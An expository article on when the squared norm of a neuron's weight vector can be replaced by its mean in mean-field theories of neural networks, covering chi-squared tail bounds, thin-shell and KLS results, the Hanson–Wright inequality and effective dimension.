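# Concentration of measure and the replacement of weight norms by their means in mean-field theories of neural networks

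## What is replaced, and in which calculations

An artificial neural network passes numbers through layers of units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the products and applies a fixed function to the sum. Training adjusts the weights until the network's outputs fit a set of examples. Large networks have too many weights to follow individually, so some theorists use methods from statistical physics, which predicts the pressure of a gas without tracking each molecule. They treat the weights as random variables and calculate the network's average behavior.

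The squared length of a neuron's incoming weight vector appears repeatedly in these calculations. It is random because the weights are random, but many authors replace it with its average, often in half a line. They justify this by concentration of measure, the tendency of a well-behaved function of many independent variables to stay close to one value with very high probability. Whether the replacement is sound depends on both the number of weights and how training affects them.

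### The network and its squared norm

The simplest case has one hidden layer of neurons between input and output. The input x is a list of d numbers, and the network computes

f(x) = Σ a_i φ(w_i·x), summed over i = 1, …, N.

Here d is the input dimension, N is the width, and w_i is the vector of hidden neuron i's d incoming weights. The neuron's pre-activation is w_i·x, φ is the activation function, and a_i is the weight from the neuron to the output. In the prior, the distribution of the weights before the data are taken into account, every entry of every w_i is an independent Gaussian with mean 0 and variance σ_w²/d. Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel (2023) use this set-up in *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks* to build a theory of grokking, the sudden rise in test accuracy that some networks show long after they have fitted their training examples. *A Simple Mean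 Field Model of Feature Learning* (Göring, Nam and colleagues, 2025) starts from the same prior on the hidden weights.

The squared norm of a weight vector is |w|² = w_1² + … + w_d². Each term has prior mean σ_w²/d, so |w|² has prior mean σ_w² whatever the input dimension. The smallest network in the experiments of Rubin and colleagues had d = 150, N = 700 and σ_w² = 0.5. Under the prior, a hidden neuron in this network has weights of typical size 0.06 and a squared norm near 0.5.

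### How the norm enters a formula

Suppose the entries of x are independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 1, a common idealisation of data. For a fixed w, w·x is a sum of independent Gaussians with variances w_1², w_2² and so on, so it is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance |w|². The average of any function of this one pre-activation over the inputs therefore depends on w only through |w|².

Learning also needs a target. Let the correct answers depend on x through a single direction w* of length 1, so that the theory has to know how strongly a neuron's output correlates with w*·x. Take as activation the error function, erf(z) = (2/√π)∫₀ᶻ e^(−t²) dt, an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1. Two standard facts about Gaussians give the correlation:

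- If u and v are jointly Gaussian with mean zero, the average of u·g(v) equals their covariance times the average of the derivative g′(v). Here u = w*·x and v = w·x, the covariance is w·w*, and the derivative of erf is (2/√π)e^(−v²).
- If v has variance s, the average of e^(−v²) is 1/√(1+2s). Here s = |w|².

Multiplying the pieces gives

average over x of (w*·x)·erf(w·x) = (2/√π) · (w·w*) / √(1 + 2|w|²).

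The numerator measures how far the weight vector points along the target direction. The denominator arises because a long weight vector pushes most pre-activations onto the flat ends of the S-curve, where further length changes nothing. Rubin and colleagues obtain the same expression from the determinant of a matrix. They also need the neuron's correlation with a cubic term in their target, (w*·x)³ − 3(w*·x). This correlation is −(4/√π)(w·w*)³/(1+2|w|²)^(3/2), which again depends on w only through w·w* and |w|².

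Whether there is a weight norm left to replace depends on the order of averaging. In the companion calculation, *Neural Networks and Quantum Field Theory* (2020) fixes two inputs x and x′ and averages erf(w·x)·erf(w·x′) over Gaussian weights. Without biases the result is (2/π)·arcsin[2K(x,x′)/√((1+2K(x,x))(1+2K(x′,x′)))], where K(x,x′) is x·x′ times the variance of a single weight. The squared lengths of the inputs appear where |w|² does in the average over inputs, and no weight norm remains because the integral over w is exact. The difficulty arises only when averaging over inputs while w is still free. A theory of learned weights has to average in that order because the distribution of w is the unknown.

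Averaging over Gaussian inputs reduces a neuron's d unknown weights to two unknowns, the overlap w·w* and the squared norm |w|². This reduction is exact, and *From high-dimensional & mean-field dynamics to dimensionless ODEs* (Arnaboldi, Stephan and colleagues, 2023) uses it to describe training. For a target with k directions, it replaces N(d+1) changing weights with N(k+N) changing norms and overlaps. With 4 neurons, 2 target directions and d = 1000, that is 24 numbers instead of 4,004. The norms remain variables in its equations. Rubin and colleagues go further and replace the squared norm of the part of w perpendicular to w* with σ_w². This leaves the overlap as the only unknown, so a distribution in 150 dimensions becomes a distribution over one variable.

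### Prior, posterior, action and order parameter

The theories that make this replacement mostly describe a network at the end of training by Langevin dynamics, in which every step moves the weights downhill on the loss and adds random noise. *Applications of Statistical Field Theory in Deep Learning* (Ringel, Rubin and colleagues, 2025), a review, explains that the weights eventually follow a distribution proportional to exp(−loss/T), where T is the strength of the noise. If the loss includes a penalty on squared weights, the exponential splits into a Gaussian factor from the penalty, called the prior, and a factor that measures the fit to the data. Their product is the posterior, the distribution of the weights given the data.

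For example, suppose a single weight w has a Gaussian prior with mean 0 and variance 1, and one measurement of w, with Gaussian noise of variance 1, gives the value 2. The posterior is proportional to exp(−w²/2 − (w−2)²/2), which is a Gaussian with mean 1 and variance 1/2. The action is the negative logarithm of this density, up to an additive constant, so here it is (w−1)², with its minimum at the most probable weight, w = 1. The average of w² rises from 1 under the prior to 1.5 under the posterior.

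The prior contributes d|w|²/(2σ_w²) to the action of a whole weight vector w. The data add a term that lowers the action of vectors that overlap with w*. In the error-function network, this term contains the factor 1 + 2|w|².

An order parameter is one of a few summary quantities that determine how a large system behaves, such as the magnetisation of a piece of iron, which summarises the orientations of its atoms. In the network with one target direction, the overlap w·w* can be an order parameter. If w* = (1, 0, …, 0), the overlap is the first weight, and the other d − 1 weights matter only through the sum of their squares. Rubin and colleagues write the probability of an order parameter Φ as exp(−d·S̃(Φ)), where the function S̃ does not grow with d. A value of Φ that is ten times less probable than the most probable value at d = 100 is therefore a hundred times less probable at d = 200,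 and for large d it is enough to find the minimum of S̃.

### Many inputs or many neurons

In these calculations, the number of weights per neuron, d, and the number of neurons in the layer, N, can both become large, often at once. As d grows, the sum w_1² + … + w_d² gains terms, and the norm of a single neuron's weight vector concentrates near its mean. Increasing N instead makes averages over the layer concentrate, even if individual neurons still vary.

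In a layer of a million neurons with d = 2, each weight vector has two Gaussian entries, so |w|² follows an exponential distribution. About one neuron in ten has a squared norm below a tenth of σ_w², and about one in seven has more than twice σ_w², but the mean of |w|² over the layer is still within roughly 0.1 per cent of σ_w². If σ_w² = 0.5, the average of 1/√(1+2|w|²) over the layer is 0.76, while replacing |w|² by its mean gives 0.71. Adding neurons reduces the sampling error in the 0.76 but doesn't close the gap between the two values, which closes only as d grows.

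Theorems about wide networks mostly concern the layer width N. Hanin (2026) states in *Neural Networks*, a primer for mathematicians, that in a random network of fixed depth, the average of a reasonable function over the neurons of a layer differs from its expected value by an amount of order 1/√N. The input dimension can stay fixed as N grows. Beyond the first hidden layer, however, each neuron has N incoming weights, so increasing N increases both the number of neurons in a layer and the number of weights entering each neuron. That may be one reason people treat the two limits as one.

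The two limits also lead to different equations. Arnaboldi and colleagues find that when d grows at fixed N and a fixed learning rate, the randomness of individual training steps leaves a lasting contribution to the norms and overlaps, proportional to the learning rate divided by N. This contribution vanishes at large width. Rubin and colleagues take both limits together, multiplying N by a factor β and d by √β. Zhou, Barbier and Goldt (2026), in *Mesoscopic learning dynamics of extensive-width neural networks*, let N and d grow in proportion. They rescale all the hidden weights after each step to keep the average squared norm over the layer constant. In the regimes they study, they observe that the individual norms also stay close to this average, which the constraint does not guarantee.

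### Four meanings of "mean field"

In a mean-field theory in physics, each unit responds to the average effect of all the others, and the theorist solves for that average self-consistently. Writers on neural networks use the name for at least four different things.

One of these calculations is signal propagation in random networks before training. Without biases, the variance of a pre-activation, given the layer below, is σ_w² times the mean of φ(z_j)² over that layer's N neurons, where z_j are their pre-activations. Replacing this mean with its expected value gives a rule for computing each layer's variance from that of the layer below. So the replaced quantity is again a squared norm, that of the layer's activations, divided by N. Hanin gives the theorem that justifies the rule at fixed depth and infinite width.

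Elsewhere "mean field" refers to a choice of scale, with a factor of 1/N in front of the sum over neurons where another common convention has 1/√N. Hanin shows that under the 1/√N convention, a training step that changes the output by order one changes the hidden pre-activations only by order 1/√N, so the hidden layer learns nothing in the limit. Under the 1/N convention, both can change by order one. The network is then an average over a distribution of neurons, and training changes that distribution. Mei, Misiakiewicz and Montanari (2019), in *Mean-field theory of two-layers neural networks*, prove that the width needed for this description to be accurate depends on how regular the data are and need not grow with the dimension. Their description keeps the full distribution of the weight vector, so it does not require replacing |w|² by its mean.

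The use of "mean field" closest to the physicist's is the self-consistent posterior of a single neuron. In the exact posterior, every hidden neuron interacts with every other. Göring and colleagues replace the summed influence of the other neurons on each one with the average output of the network, compute how one neuron behaves given that average, and require that N such neurons reproduce the average output assumed at the start. This reduces an unmanageable distribution over N × d weights to a problem about one vector with d entries. Göring and colleagues warn that this theory is distinct from mean-field scaling. Rubin and colleagues use a theory of the same family and replace the norm with its mean when they reduce the remaining d-dimensional problem.

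In statistics, mean-field variational inference means approximating a posterior by a distribution in which all weights are independent. Coker, Bruinsma and colleagues (2022), in *Wide Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks Ignore the Data*, prove that for odd activation functions such as tanh, the predictions of the best such approximation return to those of the prior as the width grows, while those of the exact posterior do not. Their result concerns the assumption of independent weights, not whether a norm concentrates.

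The replacement of |w|² by its mean is used mainly in calculating the single-neuron posterior. Signal propagation calculations make a similar replacement at every layer. Rubin and colleagues rely on the 1/N scaling as a condition for separating the output weights from the hidden ones. These calculations make no further use of variational inference.

### Why anyone wants such theories

Ringel and colleagues list practical benefits, including recipes for carrying training settings over from small networks to large ones and explanations of how performance improves with scale. They also warn that a theory's equations can be harder to solve than the network is to train. Rubin, Davidovich and Ringel (2025) address this problem in *Mitigating the Curse of Detail* by estimating only how the number of examples needed for learning scales with quantities such as width and input dimension. Another motive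 is interpretability, a field in which researchers try to work out what computation a trained network performs. They usually do this by taking the network apart after training, but a good theory can predict the computation in advance. For addition modulo a prime number, the grokking theory of Rubin and colleagues yields weights that match the cosine patterns of an explicit solution Andrey Gromov had published earlier in 2023.

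### What the replacement takes for granted

Whether |w|² varies little from one neuron to the next depends on the distribution. The prior is the easy case because the entries are independent with known variance, but a theory of learning needs the posterior, in which the data reweight the prior by an exponential factor. It is also not obvious which value the norm would concentrate around. In the one-weight example, a single measurement raised the average of w² from 1 to 1.5, so a norm could be nearly constant across neurons and still be far from σ_w². In their 2025 scaling work, Rubin and colleagues replace a weakly varying average over neurons with its expected value under the distribution they fit to successful learning, rather than its prior mean. The variation that remains can still affect the formula. With σ_w² = 0.5, a neuron whose squared norm is 0.6 has a factor 1/√(1+2|w|²) about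 5 per cent below the one the replacement assigns to it. That error may be tolerable in a plain average, but in the action the square of this factor appears inside an exponent with a prefactor d, where an error of a few per cent need not stay small.

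## Why the squared norm of a random weight vector varies little

Under the prior, each entry of a weight vector w equals σ_w z_j/√d, where z_1, …, z_d are independent standard Gaussians (mean 0, variance 1), and

|w|² = (σ_w²/d) · (z_1² + … + z_d²).

The sum in brackets follows a chi-squared distribution with d degrees of freedom. Write E for an average. A standard Gaussian has E[z²] = 1 and E[z⁴] = 3, and the rest follows from these two numbers:

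- Each z_j² has mean 1 and variance E[z⁴] − (E[z²])² = 2.
- Variances of independent quantities add, so the sum has mean d and variance 2d.
- The factor σ_w²/d multiplies the mean by σ_w²/d and the variance by its square, so |w|² has mean σ_w² and variance 2σ_w⁴/d.

The standard deviation of |w|² is therefore √(2/d) times its mean. The mean grows in proportion to d, but the standard deviation grows only in proportion to √d, because unusually large squared entries partly offset unusually small ones.

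| Input dimension d | Relative standard deviation of the squared norm | Range containing 95 per cent of neurons, in multiples of σ_w² |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45% | 0.32 to 2.05 |
| 150 | 11.5% | 0.79 to 1.24 |
| 784 | 5% | 0.90 to 1.10 |
| 4096 | 2.2% | 0.96 to 1.04 |

The value 150 comes from Rubin and colleagues' smallest network, and 784 is the number of pixels in a 28 × 28 image. With σ_w² = 0.5 and d = 150, the standard deviation of |w|² is 0.058. Halving this standard deviation requires four times as many weights, and reducing it to 1 per cent of the mean requires 20,000 weights.

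### The thin shell

The length of the unscaled vector z = (z_1, …, z_d) has about the same standard deviation whatever the dimension. The squared length has mean d and standard deviation √(2d). Near d, the square root function has slope 1/(2√d), so the standard deviation of the length is about √(2d)/(2√d) = 1/√2, or 0.7. The length is about 12.2 ± 0.7 at d = 150 and 1000 ± 0.7 at d = 1,000,000.

The difference |z|² − d factors as (|z| − √d)(|z| + √d), and |z| + √d is at least √d. Therefore (|z| − √d)² is at most (|z|² − d)²/d, which has average 2, so the average of (|z| − √d)² is at most 2.

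Almost all the probability of a high-dimensional standard Gaussian lies in a thin shell around a sphere of radius √d. With the network's weight scaling, the radius is σ_w and the standard deviation of the norm is about σ_w/√(2d). For the network with d = 150, the norm is 0.71 ± 0.04. The Gaussian density depends only on the norm, so the direction of w is uniformly random and independent of the norm. Under the prior, replacing the norm by its mean therefore amounts to drawing w uniformly from a sphere.

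Weight vectors concentrate in the shell even though the Gaussian density is highest at zero, because probability is density times volume and there is far less volume near the origin. At d = 150, the density of z at the origin is e^75, or about 4 × 10³², times its density at distance √d. But a ball of radius √d/2 has 2^150, or about 10⁴⁵, times less volume than a ball of radius √d. The smaller ball contains less than one part in 10¹² of the probability, so practically no neuron has weights near zero.

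An action written in terms of the norm must also account for volume. The density of s = |w|² is proportional to s^(d/2−1) · e^(−ds/(2σ_w²)), where the power of s is the volume factor. The density peaks at σ_w²(1 − 2/d), which is 0.987σ_w² at d = 150. The action for s must therefore contain −(d/2 − 1) ln s as well as the prior's ds/(2σ_w²), because without the logarithm its minimum would be at s = 0.

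### Entries that are not Gaussian

The calculation used only one fact specific to the Gaussian distribution, E[z⁴] = 3. For independent entries with mean 0 and variance 1, E[z⁴] is the kurtosis, a measure of how often an entry is far from its mean. The variance of each squared entry is the kurtosis minus 1, so the relative variance of |w|² is (kurtosis − 1)/d.

| Distribution of each entry | Kurtosis | Relative variance of the squared norm | Relative standard deviation at d = 150 |
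|---|---|---|---|
| +1 or −1 with equal probability | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Uniform on an interval | 1.8 | 0.8/d | 7.3% |
| Gaussian | 3 | 2/d | 11.5% |
| Exponential, shifted to mean 0 | 9 | 8/d | 23.1% |

The first row is a good test case for any theory that corrects for a fluctuating norm, because the correction has to vanish for these weights. Every weight is +σ_w/√d or −σ_w/√d, so every squared weight is exactly σ_w²/d and |w|² = σ_w², even at d = 1. The vector is still random, since it can be any of the 2^d corners of a cube, but all the corners are the same distance from the center. A norm can therefore be constant for reasons unrelated to high dimension.

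The formula holds only if the entries have equal variance and finite kurtosis, which some heavy-tailed distributions lack. If the variances differ, a smaller effective dimension replaces d.

### How rare large deviations are

A small variance gives only a weak bound on the chance of a large deviation. By Chebyshev's inequality, the chance of a deviation of k standard deviations or more is at most 1/k². At d = 150, a squared norm of 1.5σ_w² is 4.3 standard deviations above the mean, so at most 5.3 per cent of neurons can exceed it.

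Independence allows a far better bound. For t between 0 and 1/2, the average of e^(tz²) is 1/√(1−2t), so the average of e^(t|z|²), a product of d independent factors, is (1−2t)^(−d/2). Whenever |z|² is at least (1+ε)d, this exponential is at least e^(t(1+ε)d). The probability of that event therefore cannot exceed (1−2t)^(−d/2) · e^(−t(1+ε)d). Choosing t = ε/(2(1+ε)), which makes the bound smallest, gives

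P(|w|² ≥ (1+ε)σ_w²) ≤ exp[−(d/2)(ε − ln(1+ε))].

Laurent and Massart (2000), in *Adaptive Estimation of a Quadratic Functional by Model Selection*, needed bounds of this kind to estimate the squared length of an unknown signal from noisy observations. Their version is slightly weaker but easier to use. For every x > 0:

- |w|² ≥ σ_w²(1 + 2√(x/d) + 2x/d) with probability at most e^(−x);
- |w|² ≤ σ_w²(1 − 2√(x/d)) with probability at most e^(−x).

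At d = 150, the first expression equals 1.5σ_w² when x = 6.43, so the probability that a neuron's squared norm starts above this value is at most 0.16 per cent. The actual probability is about 0.007 per cent, so among 700 neurons, the chance that at least one starts above it is about 5 per cent. The probability that a neuron's squared norm starts below 0.5σ_w² is at most e^(−150/16), or about 0.008 per cent.

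With ten times as many inputs, Laurent and Massart's bound on the probability that the squared norm exceeds 1.5σ_w² falls from 0.0016 to about 10⁻²⁸, while Chebyshev's falls only to 0.005. The exponent in Laurent and Massart's bound is proportional to d, as is the action of an order parameter in a mean-field theory. Under the prior, the squared norm is exponentially unlikely to be far from σ_w², but a data term that also grows in proportion to d can counteract this.

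### Functions other than the norm

The squared norm is one example of a general phenomenon. A function f is L-Lipschitz if changing its argument by a distance r never changes its value by more than Lr. For a standard Gaussian vector z in any dimension, every such function satisfies

P(|f(z) − E[f(z)]| ≥ t) ≤ 2e^(−t²/(2L²)).

The right-hand side does not depend on the dimension. The length |z| is 1-Lipschitz by the triangle inequality, so in any dimension the probability that it differs from its mean by 3 or more is at most 2.2 per cent. The squared length is not Lipschitz, because its slope 2|z| grows with distance from the origin. The upper chi-squared bound therefore contains the additional term 2x/d, which dominates for very large deviations.

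This bound limits absolute fluctuations, not fluctuations relative to the mean. The overlap of z with a fixed unit vector is also 1-Lipschitz, and its standard deviation is 1, slightly more than the 0.7 for the length of z. But the length has a mean near √d and the overlap has mean zero, so only the length is nearly constant in relative terms. This is why Rubin and colleagues could fix the norm of the remaining part of w while keeping the overlap as an unknown.

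One way to prove such bounds is to start from a Poincaré inequality, which bounds the variance of a function f by a constant C_P times the mean of its squared gradient. For a standard Gaussian, C_P = 1, and taking f = |z|² gives a variance of at most 4d, twice the true value. *Geometric Functional Inequalities for Markov Processes* (2026) shows how a Poincaré inequality leads to tails that decay like e^(−ct) for Lipschitz functions. It also shows that this rate can't be improved in general, because the exponential distribution satisfies a Poincaré inequality and has exactly such tails. The Gaussian rate e^(−ct²) follows from a stronger condition, the logarithmic Sobolev inequality.

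Nineteenth-century physicists already knew that the kinetic energy of an ideal gas, a sum of squared Gaussian velocities, hardly fluctuates. This is a special case of concentration of measure, an idea that goes back to Paul Lévy's work on the geometry of spheres. Among all regions covering a given fraction of a sphere, a round cap has the least area within a given distance of it. For regions covering half the sphere, that cap is a hemisphere, and in high dimension nearly all of the sphere lies close to a hemisphere's edge. On the unit sphere in 150 dimensions, for example, less than 0.12 per cent of the surface is more than 0.3 above the equator. Almost all of the sphere is therefore near the set where a Lipschitz function is at most its median, and also near the set where it is at least its median, so the function is close to its median on almost all of the sphere.

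Vitali Milman turned Lévy's observation into a general method in the early 1970s. He used it to give a new proof of Dvoretzky's theorem that every high-dimensional convex body symmetric about its center has nearly round slices. Michel Talagrand later developed the theory for functions of many independent variables. In a 1996 article, he summarized the principle that such a function is nearly constant if it varies smoothly and no single variable has much influence on it.

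### Weights that depend on one another

Training makes the weights of a neuron depend on one another, so the variance of their squared norm is no longer the sum of the variances of their squares. Even if the weights are uncorrelated, their squared norm can still vary widely. Suppose a single coin toss decides whether to multiply a d-dimensional standard Gaussian vector by √0.5 or by √1.5. The entries of the resulting vector X are uncorrelated and have variance 1, but in high dimension |X|² is almost always close to 0.5d or 1.5d rather than to its mean d.

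Geometers have found a condition that excludes such cases without requiring independence. A density is log-concave if its logarithm is concave on a convex region and the density is zero elsewhere. In mean-field theory, this means that the action is convex. Examples include every Gaussian and the uniform distribution on any bounded convex body. A random vector X is isotropic if its entries have mean 0, variance 1 and no correlation with one another. The coin-toss vector is isotropic but, in high dimension, not log-concave.

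Anttila, Ball and Perissinaki conjectured that isotropic log-concave vectors concentrate in a thin shell, and Bobkov and Koldobsky stated the conjecture as a bound on the variance of |X|². The first general result, by Klartag, allowed a shell of width √d/log d, barely thinner than its radius. Later proofs reduced this to d^(1/4), then to a power of log d, then to log log d. Klartag and Lehec (2026), in *Thin-shell bounds via parallel coupling*, completed the proof, which they first posted in July 2025. There is a constant C such that

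Var(|X|²) ≤ C·d

for every isotropic log-concave vector in every dimension. By the same short argument as for the Gaussian, the length then differs from √d by an amount of order 1. As Klartag and Lehec remark, log-concave vectors behave as well in this respect as vectors with independent entries.

Klartag and Lehec's proof relies on tilting, which means multiplying the density at x by e^(θ·x) for a fixed vector θ and rescaling the result to total probability 1. An earlier inequality bounds Var(|X|²) by four times a sum of d terms, each of which measures how far probability has to move to produce a slight tilt along one coordinate. Klartag and Lehec pair random vectors from two different tilts so that the partners stay close together, which keeps the sum below a constant times d.

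### The sharp constant

Chen and Klartag (2026), in *Digesting the proof of the sharp thin-shell inequality*, found the best possible constant:

Var(|X|²) ≤ 8d.

Independent exponential entries, shifted to mean zero, attain this bound. If Y is exponential with mean 1, then E[Y^r] = r! for whole numbers r. Expanding (Y − 1)⁴ gives E[(Y − 1)⁴] = 24 − 4·6 + 6·2 − 4·1 + 1 = 9. The shifted variable has variance 1, so its square has variance 9 − 1 = 8, and the squared norm of a vector of d independent copies has variance 8d. The logarithm of the exponential density is a straight line, so this distribution is only just log-concave.

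GPT-5.6 Pro, an OpenAI language model, produced the proof in response to Chen's prompts. The proof represents X as the gradient of a convex function ψ at an auxiliary random vector with density e^(−ψ). Let H be the matrix of second derivatives of ψ, so that the average of H is the identity matrix. Let N be the average sum of the squared entries of H, and let D be the average squared gradient of those entries, measured in a geometry that ψ defines. A Poincaré inequality gives N − d ≤ D, and an identity for the derivatives of H gives 2D ≤ N, so N ≤ 2d. Since Var(|X|²) ≤ 4N, the variance is at most 8d.

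For weights scaled to variance σ_w²/d, the relative standard deviation of |w|² is then at most √(8/d), which is twice the Gaussian value and comes to 23 per cent at d = 150. Chen and Klartag obtain a smaller maximum for vectors distributed uniformly in a convex body. A regular simplex (the high-dimensional analogue of a triangle) attains this maximum, which is 16 per cent at d = 150. The squared norm of the coin-toss vector has variance 0.25d² + 2.5d, which exceeds 8d when d is above 22.

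Rubin and colleagues need only the squared norm of the weight vector's component perpendicular to the target direction. Letwin (2026), in *The KLS constant is O(log^(1/4) n)*, shows that for any isotropic log-concave vector X and any symmetric matrix M, the variance of X·MX is at most 8 times the trace of M². If M is the projection that removes the target direction, X·MX is this squared norm, and its variance is at most 8(d − 1).

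The Kannan–Lovász–Simonovits conjecture of 1995 extends the result from quadratic expressions to Lipschitz functions. It states that the same Poincaré constant holds for all isotropic log-concave vectors in all dimensions. Three papers proved it in October 2026: *An O(1) Bound for the KLS Constant* (Song and Zhang, 2026), *Presenting a proof of the Kannan-Lovász-Simonovits conjecture* (Bizeul, Klartag and Lehec, 2026), and *A Dimension-Free Bound on the Poincaré Constant of Isotropic Log-Concave Measures* (Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan, 2026). Bizeul and colleagues credit ChatGPT with most of the ideas in their proof.

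A 1-Lipschitz function of such a vector therefore deviates from its mean by t or more with probability at most 2e^(−ct), where c does not depend on the dimension. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan show that the Poincaré constant is at most 25. This bounds the variance of the squared norm by 100d, so the earlier bound of 8d is more useful.

The thin shell also matters for inputs. The formulas that depend on w through |w|² assume Gaussian inputs. *Revisiting the Bobkov-Chistyakov-Götze theorem on approximately Gaussian marginals* (Klartag, 2026) relaxes this assumption. If x is isotropic and log-concave, then for at least nine in ten directions of w, the cumulative distribution of w·x/|w| differs from the Gaussian one by at most C/d at every point, where C is a constant. Weight vectors drawn from the prior have uniformly random directions, so this bound holds for most of them. Trained weight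 vectors may point in the exceptional directions, where the bound can fail.

### Why a posterior need not be log-concave

The prior on the weights is log-concave, and its action has curvature d/σ_w² in every direction. The posterior stays log-concave as long as the data term's curvature is never below −d/σ_w² in any direction.

If some upward curvature k remains in every direction, the Poincaré constant is at most 1/k, a classical result surveyed in *The Localization Method for High-dimensional Inequalities* (Kook and Vempala, 2025). If the data term removes at most half the prior's curvature, we can take k = d/(2σ_w²). The variance of |w|² is then at most 8σ_w²·E[|w|²]/d, and the norm still concentrates. In the theory of Rubin and colleagues, however, the data term has the same factor d as the prior term, so it is not guaranteed to be weaker.

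The posterior can fail to be log-concave because of symmetry. The error function is odd, so reversing the signs of both a neuron's incoming weights and its output weight leaves the network's output unchanged. If the data favor weight vectors with overlap +m with the target direction, they favor overlap −m equally. Once the neuron has clearly learned the direction, the distribution of its overlap has two separate peaks. A log-concave posterior would give only one peak, because every projection of a log-concave vector onto a line is log-concave. Swapping two neurons has a similar effect in the joint posterior of the whole layer. If they have learned different things, both arrangements are equally probable and the region between them is less probable.

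Without log-concavity, the theorem no longer guarantees that the norm concentrates, but it may still do so. Weight vectors at the two peaks +m and −m can have the same length, and vectors with entries ±σ_w/√d all have the same norm, although their distribution is far from log-concave.

Conversely, a log-concave posterior does not guarantee that the squared norm stays near its prior mean. In the earlier one-weight example, a measurement moved a Gaussian weight from mean 0 and variance 1 to mean 1 and variance 1/2. For 150 independent copies of that weight, the joint posterior is log-concave, and |w|² has mean 225 and standard deviation 19. The standard deviation is 8.6 per cent of the mean, down from 11.5 per cent under the prior. But the prior mean was 150, and the prior probability that |w|² exceeds 225 was 7 in 100,000.

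## Weight distributions whose norm does not settle

The estimate √(2/d) for the relative standard deviation of |w|² assumes that the weights are independent and light-tailed under the prior, with equal variances. It is also useful only if |w|² is the quantity that enters the theory, which depends on the inputs. When one of these assumptions fails, the relevant quantity can vary by tens of per cent between neurons, even with thousands of weights per neuron.

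### Unequal variances

Let w be Gaussian with mean zero and covariance matrix Σ, whose entry in row i and column j is the average of w_i w_j. Rotating the axes to line up with the eigenvectors of Σ leaves the norm unchanged and makes the coordinates independent. Their variances are the eigenvalues λ_1, …, λ_d, so

|w|² = λ_1 z_1² + … + λ_d z_d²,

where the z_j are independent standard Gaussians. The mean is the trace tr Σ, which is the sum of the eigenvalues. Each z_j² has variance 2, so the variance is 2 tr Σ², twice the sum of their squares. The relative variance is therefore

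2 tr Σ²/(tr Σ)² = 2/d_eff, with d_eff = (tr Σ)²/tr Σ².

The number d_eff is the effective dimension, also called the participation ratio. If n eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, it equals n. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (2025) describes it as a softer version of the rank, because shrinking one of the n equal eigenvalues to zero lowers d_eff gradually from n to n − 1.

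If one direction carries half the expected squared norm and the other d − 1 directions share the rest equally, then λ_1 = σ_w²/2, every other eigenvalue is σ_w²/(2(d−1)), and tr Σ² = (σ_w⁴/4)(1 + 1/(d−1)). The effective dimension is 4(d−1)/d, which is 3.97 at d = 150 and stays below 4 for all d. The relative standard deviation of the squared norm is about 71 per cent at d = 150. As d grows, the sum of the small terms approaches σ_w²/2, but the large term is still σ_w²z²/2 for a single Gaussian z. About two-thirds of neurons then have a squared norm below the mean, and one in twenty has more than 2.4 times the mean.

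If one direction accounts for a share s of the expected squared norm, tr Σ² is at least s²(tr Σ)², so the effective dimension is at most 1/s². With s = 0.1, the relative standard deviation of the squared norm stays above 14 per cent in any dimension.

A theorist who knows the dominant directions can treat them separately, as Rubin and colleagues do with the target direction. After the k leading directions are removed, the effective dimension of the remainder is

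R_k = (λ_{k+1} + … + λ_d)² / (λ_{k+1}² + … + λ_d²).

*Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression* (2019) uses this quantity to study when a linear model can fit noisy data exactly and still predict well. In the example, R_0 is about 4 but R_1 is d − 1, so one extra unknown restores concentration.

### The Hanson–Wright inequality

The variance again says little about rare deviations. The Hanson–Wright inequality bounds them for any quadratic expression in independent variables, including those that are not Gaussian. It requires sub-Gaussian variables, whose tails decay at least as fast as a Gaussian's. One way to measure their spread is by the smallest K for which the average of exp(X_i²/K²) is at most 2. Rudelson and Vershynin (2013), in *Hanson-Wright inequality and sub-gaussian concentration*, give the modern form. If X has independent sub-Gaussian entries with mean zero and spread at most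 K, then for every matrix A and every t ≥ 0,

P(|XᵀAX − E[XᵀAX]| > t) ≤ 2 exp[−c · min(t²/(K⁴‖A‖_F²), t/(K²‖A‖))].

Here ‖A‖_F² is the sum of the squared entries of A, ‖A‖ is the largest factor by which A can stretch a vector, and c is a positive constant that does not depend on A or the dimension. Hanson and Wright's 1971 version is weaker because its second term uses the matrix of absolute values |a_ij| in place of A, and the norm of that matrix can be much larger.

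To apply the inequality to weights, write w = Σ^(1/2)X, where the entries of X have variance 1. Then |w|² = XᵀΣX, ‖Σ‖_F² = tr Σ², and ‖Σ‖ is the largest eigenvalue. For a relative deviation ε, meaning t = ε tr Σ, the exponent becomes

−c · min(ε²d_eff/K⁴, εr/K²), with r = tr Σ/λ_1.

The effective dimension d_eff controls small deviations, and r controls large ones. *An Agnostic View on the Cost of Overfitting in (Kernel) Ridge Regression* (2023) gives the bounds r ≤ d_eff ≤ r², so if one grows without limit, the other does too. When all variances are equal, both equal d, and the probability of a large deviation falls exponentially in d. When one direction carries half the expected squared norm, r = 2 and d_eff is about 4, so the exponent no longer grows with d.

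To prove the Hanson-Wright inequality, Rudelson and Vershynin split XᵀAX into a diagonal part, which is a weighted sum of the squares X_i², and an off-diagonal part made of products X_iX_j. Because the X_i are independent, the terms of the diagonal part are too, so a standard tail bound covers it. The products are not independent, and most proofs handle them by decoupling, which replaces one factor in each product with an independent variable. *An Elementary Proof of the Hanson-Wright Inequality* (2025) avoids decoupling by adding the products one variable at a time.

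The variance bound also holds for log-concave weight vectors with dependent entries. If w has mean zero, Letwin's bound on quadratic expressions, with Σ as the matrix, gives a relative variance of at most 8/d_eff. This bound is weak when a few directions dominate, because d_eff is then small, so log-concavity alone does not guarantee a nearly constant norm.

### Inputs with structure

If the inputs have mean zero and covariance matrix C, instead of independent entries of variance 1, the variance of w·x over the data is

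wᵀCw = sum over i and j of w_i C_ij w_j.

The data-weighted norm wᵀCw equals |w|² only when C is the identity matrix. For Gaussian inputs, the correlation between w*·x and the response of an error-function neuron is (2/√π) · (w*ᵀCw)/√(1 + 2wᵀCw). A theory of learning from such inputs therefore requires wᵀCw to concentrate, which it may not do even if |w|² does.

Rotating the axes does not change the prior distribution of w, so in the eigenbasis of C, wᵀCw is a sum of independent squares weighted by the eigenvalues of C. Its mean is σ_w² tr C/d. Its relative variance is 2 tr C²/(tr C)², which is 2/d with d replaced by the effective dimension of the inputs, (tr C)²/tr C².

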